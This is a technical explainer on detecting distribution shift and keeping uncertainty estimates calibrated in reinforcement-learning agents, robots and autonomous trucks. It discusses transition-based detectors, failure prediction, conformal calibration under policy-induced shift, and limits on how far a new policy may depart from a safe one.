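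Comparing inputs with the training data, as SafeML does, can also miss a shift. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 70% and has a working camera. Later, it starts on the left with probability 30% and the camera is mirrored. In both cases, 70% of first images show "left", so comparing image frequencies reveals no difference. The fault becomes visible only when the agent moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

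The error measured after each step, however, doubled on the slippery floor. A truck could use the same signal. If it brakes for one second from 15 m/s and its model predicts a speed of 12 m/s, a measured speed of 14 m/s would reveal the ice. But the truck gets this measurement only after braking hard enough to slip, and by then it has travelled another 14.5 m.

### Detecting a shift from transitions

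A *transition* is a step from one state to the next. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, built a detector that checks whether transitions are familiar, not just states:

1. Five networks learn to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one, using transitions from the training environment.
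2. The method records the reconstruction errors for further transitions from the same environment and sorts them from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the error a fraction δ of the way up the list as a threshold.
4. In operation, it raises an alarm if all five networks have errors at or above the threshold.

On ice, a familiar state and a familiar action lead to an unfamiliar next state, so the errors should rise.

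The paper states that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, so with δ at 5% the detector would catch at least 95% of shifted transitions. The method can't support a guarantee this strong, because the threshold is set using only ordinary transitions, which contain no information about how large the errors will be after a shift. For a single network, the 95% holds if shifted transitions tend to produce errors at least as large as ordinary ones. With five networks whose errors must all exceed the threshold, the same assumption guarantees only 75%, because each network could miss a different 5%.

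The threshold is also so low that about 95% of ordinary errors exceed it. A single network would therefore raise an alarm at about 95% of ordinary transitions. Requiring all five networks to exceed the threshold would reduce this to 77% if their errors were independent. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate causes many false alarms. With ordinary data alone, conformal prediction can guarantee only a limit on false alarms, which requires a threshold near the top of the list.

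Their main results use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two shifted cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two ordinary ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The shifted case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A high AUROC means that some threshold may work well, but engineers may not have found it.

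The detector's AUROC in four simulated control tasks was between 0.76 and 0.88 overall, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for changed physics and disturbed actions. In a task with a four-legged robot, an older detector that used the agent's uncertainty about values scored 0.88 for unfamiliar states but 0.38, which is worse than guessing, when the researchers changed the strength of the motors. The new detector scored 0.86 for the changed motors. In the other three tasks, the older detector scored between 0.58 and 0.67 for changed physics.

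### Predicting failure instead of novelty

Many shifts are harmless, so predicting whether the robot will fail may be more useful than detecting the shift. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tests failure prediction on models that convert camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn from demonstrations, not by reinforcement.

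The method makes four copies of a trained model and adds small random changes to some of their parameters. All five versions receive the same input, and the variance of their proposed actions is the uncertainty estimate. Only the original controls the robot. This avoids having to train an ensemble, though the robot's computer still has to run all five versions.

Lee and Har used 6,000 simulated runs in which they moved objects, changed the surroundings, or changed an object's colour, texture or size. The new method averaged an AUROC of 0.866, where AUROC is the probability that a failed run has a higher score than a successful one. The table compares the method with four alternatives, with results for each type of shift averaged over four groups of tasks.

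| Method | Moved objects | New surroundings | Changed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between altered copies | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Variance of repeated random actions | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Entropy of repeated random actions | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Novelty, from a trained network's error | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Novelty, from distance to familiar data | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The averages combine very different results. For moved objects, the new method scored 0.96 in one group of tasks and 0.64 in another. At the threshold the researchers set, the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it did not flag averaged 76%.

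Novelty is a good warning only where it usually leads to failure. In one group of tasks with changed objects, the robot succeeded in 94% of runs, but the novelty detector based on distance seems to have raised an alarm at the first step of almost every run, which would have stopped the robot for no reason. The other novelty detector did best in a small test on a real arm, which had learned with a green cup and now had to pick up a black one. It scored 0.95 over 50 runs, compared with 0.86 for the new method.

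Lee and Har set their alarm threshold with conformal prediction, using successful runs under familiar conditions. This guarantees that at most 5% of such runs will cause a false alarm. The guarantee does not cover runs after conditions change, or the share of failures detected.

### When the policy causes the shift

An uncertainty wrapper's bound and a fixed conformal radius are stored numbers, so they stay the same after a shift until someone recalibrates them. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman and Deshmukh, 2026) names traffic density, visibility and social norms as conditions that can change how other road users behave and so invalidate a conformal guarantee. A change to the vehicle's own controller can also change how they behave, and *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an *endogenous* shift. Wibowo and colleagues would not count it as a shift if pedestrians still react to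 cars by the same rule, but the calibration data still go out of date because the car now puts pedestrians in different situations.

A policy can also change its own data even when no one reacts to it. *Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (2026) describes uncrewed boats that map an oil spill and use uncertainty estimates to choose where to measure. Boats guided by neural networks took 49% to 82% of their measurements on the spill, compared with about 30% for boats following a simpler rule. The ensemble's errors grew under this shift, while its uncertainty estimates fell as measurements accumulated.

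*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) measures how badly out-of-date calibration can fail. In its simulation, a car plans a path past a pedestrian who moves away as it approaches, but the forecaster assumes that the pedestrian walks straight on. Calibrating without the car present, or only once at the start, would give a radius of about 0.54 m around the forecast path, when about 0.78 m was needed. With the smaller radius, coverage of the pedestrian's whole path fell almost to zero, against a target of 90%.

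This collapse is probably so complete because the simulated pedestrians all react by the same rule, with random variation of only about 0.1 m, so a radius that is too small for one is too small for nearly all. Real errors would vary more. If they followed an exponential distribution, for example, and all grew by half, coverage would fall from 90% to about 78%.

The proposed remedy is to recalibrate after every policy update and to add a margin for how others may react to the next one. The team observes 1,000 runs under the current policy and calculates the radius q that those runs require. The next radius r′ must then satisfy

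r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

Here r is the current radius, and κ is the most a pedestrian's path can shift per metre of change in the radius. If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). For example, if r is 2 m, q is 0.6 m and κ is 0.5, the next radius is 1.07 m. Going straight to 0.6 m would let the car pass much closer, and pedestrians might then react in ways that do not appear in the 1,000 runs.

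In the simulation, recalibrating with the margin kept coverage at its target while the radius shrank to about 0.78 m. Without the margin, coverage was near zero in the early rounds, although it later recovered. The guarantee holds only if κ is correct and the first radius is already safe. For real pedestrians, engineers would have to estimate κ, and 1,000 encounters per update is a lot to collect.

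In a second simulation, where one drone flew among five others, there was no such collapse, and every calibration method avoided all collisions. The other drones had trained together to avoid each other, so a change in one drone's policy affected them little. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares the guarantees of related methods. One method guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. Another guarantees that repeated calibration will converge, but not that coverage will hold after each update.

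### Limiting how far a new policy may depart

Engineers often have a cautious policy with a known record and a new, untried policy. Suppose the cautious policy overtakes in 10% of decisions, 5% of those overtakes break a traffic rule, and no other decisions do. Its violation rate is then 0.5%. The new policy would overtake in 50% of decisions.

*Reweighting* estimates the new policy's violation rate from the old records. Each recorded decision is weighted by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For an overtake, the weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the five violations in 1,000 recorded decisions count as 25, and the estimated rate is 2.5%. If the limit is 1%, the vehicle may overtake in at most 20% of decisions.

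Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, find such a compromise automatically by capping how much more likely any action may become:

capped probability ∝ min(new probability, β × safe probability)

With β at 1.25, overtaking gets min(0.5, 0.125) = 0.125 and staying in lane gets min(0.5, 1.125) = 0.5. Dividing each by their sum, 0.625, gives 20% for overtaking and 80% for staying in lane.

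| | Safe policy | New policy | Capped policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions to overtake | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Weight of a recorded overtake | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Violation rate | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

The vehicle can apply the cap without retraining. The new policy proposes an action, and the software accepts every proposal to stay in lane but only one in four proposals to overtake. After a rejection, the policy proposes again.

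To choose β, the method starts with a value so low that the capped policy equals the safe one, then raises it step by step. At each step it calculates the weighted violation rate, adding one imaginary violation with the largest possible weight to allow for limited data. It keeps the last value before the rate exceeds the limit. With the 1,000 records above, the imaginary violation lowers the permitted share of overtakes from 20% to about 17%. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, the share would be 19.6%.

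Testing many candidate policies and picking the boldest one that looks safe would favour candidates with luckily low estimates. The guarantee of Prinster and colleagues takes this selection into account:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

α is the chosen limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the average relative change in β if one calibration record were different. In the overtaking example, α is 0.01 and B is 1. If ε were also 0.01, the formula would guarantee a violation rate of about 2%, twice the limit. Strict limits therefore require enough data that no single record matters much. The guarantee is an average over situations, and it assumes exact weights, which the experiments only approximated because they are too expensive to calculate.

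The method also assumes a stationary environment, in which only the agent's choices change. If other drivers respond to frequent overtaking by closing gaps, and 8% of overtakes then break a rule, the capped policy's violation rate is 1.6%. Driving fits this assumption poorly even when other drivers don't react, because an overtake changes which situations the vehicle meets next. The safe policy must also have tried the actions in question. If it never overtook in rain, its records contain no evidence about overtaking in rain.

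Prinster and colleagues did not test the method on vehicles. In one of their three main experiments, they used a related method to remove false claims from answers to medical questions. In another, they chose which data a model should learn from, with a violation limit of 20%. In the third, they designed artificial sequences that imitate problems in molecule design. Over 80% of the proposed sequences became unusable without control, and limits above 60% slightly improved the results by reducing wasted attempts. The method kept violations under control in these tests, but a vehicle would need limits far below 20%.

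### Recalibrating during operation

Recalibration requires *labels*, records of what was actually true, and some arrive much sooner than others.

| Estimate | Label | Earliest arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | Measured next state | One step later |
| Region around a forecast position | Person's actual position | End of the forecast, for example two seconds later |
| Distribution of returns | All rewards up to the end of the crossing | 16 to 71 seconds on average in the truck simulations |
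| Chance of a perception error | What the image really showed | When the vehicle gets a better view or a person checks the image |
| Rate of rule violations | A judgement on each manoeuvre | After a review |

A change in the rate of a rare event takes many decisions to detect, even if each outcome is labeled immediately. At a violation rate of 0.5%, engineers expect five violations in 1,000 decisions. If they treat eight or more as evidence that the rate has risen, they will raise a false alarm about 13% of the time and miss a doubling of the rate about 22% of the time.

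The truck's caution also affects which labels it collects. If it stops whenever its uncertainty is high, nobody learns whether "go" would have been safe. The new labels then come mostly from easy cases, and recalibrating on them could make the system overconfident in hard cases. Forcing "go" in a simulator helps only if the simulator reproduces the new conditions.

Correcting an uncertainty estimate does not correct the policy. On ice, adaptive conformal inference may widen the prediction regions until they again contain 90% of positions, while the policy still brakes as if the road were dry. Coverage would then look normal, but wider regions, say 2 m instead of 0.5 m, would show that conditions had changed.

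At some point, a system should stop operating instead of recalibrating. Wibowo and colleagues suggest comparing average performance before and after a suspected change, but they warn that a drop neither proves a change nor identifies its cause. Prinster and colleagues recommend statistical monitoring for changes in the situations an agent encounters. Neither proposal specifies who decides that a vehicle has left its approved conditions.

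The vehicle has to switch to its fallback policy automatically, because a truck sliding on ice cannot wait for a person to decide. Engineers can set the limits that trigger the switch in advance. Returning the vehicle to service requires evidence that the system is safe in the new conditions. The decision to return it should not rest with the software that recalibrates itself, or solely with a company that loses money while its vehicles stand still. One workable rule would be to approve a range for automatic recalibration, such as error radii of up to 1 m, and to require a new safety review before the vehicle operates outside it.
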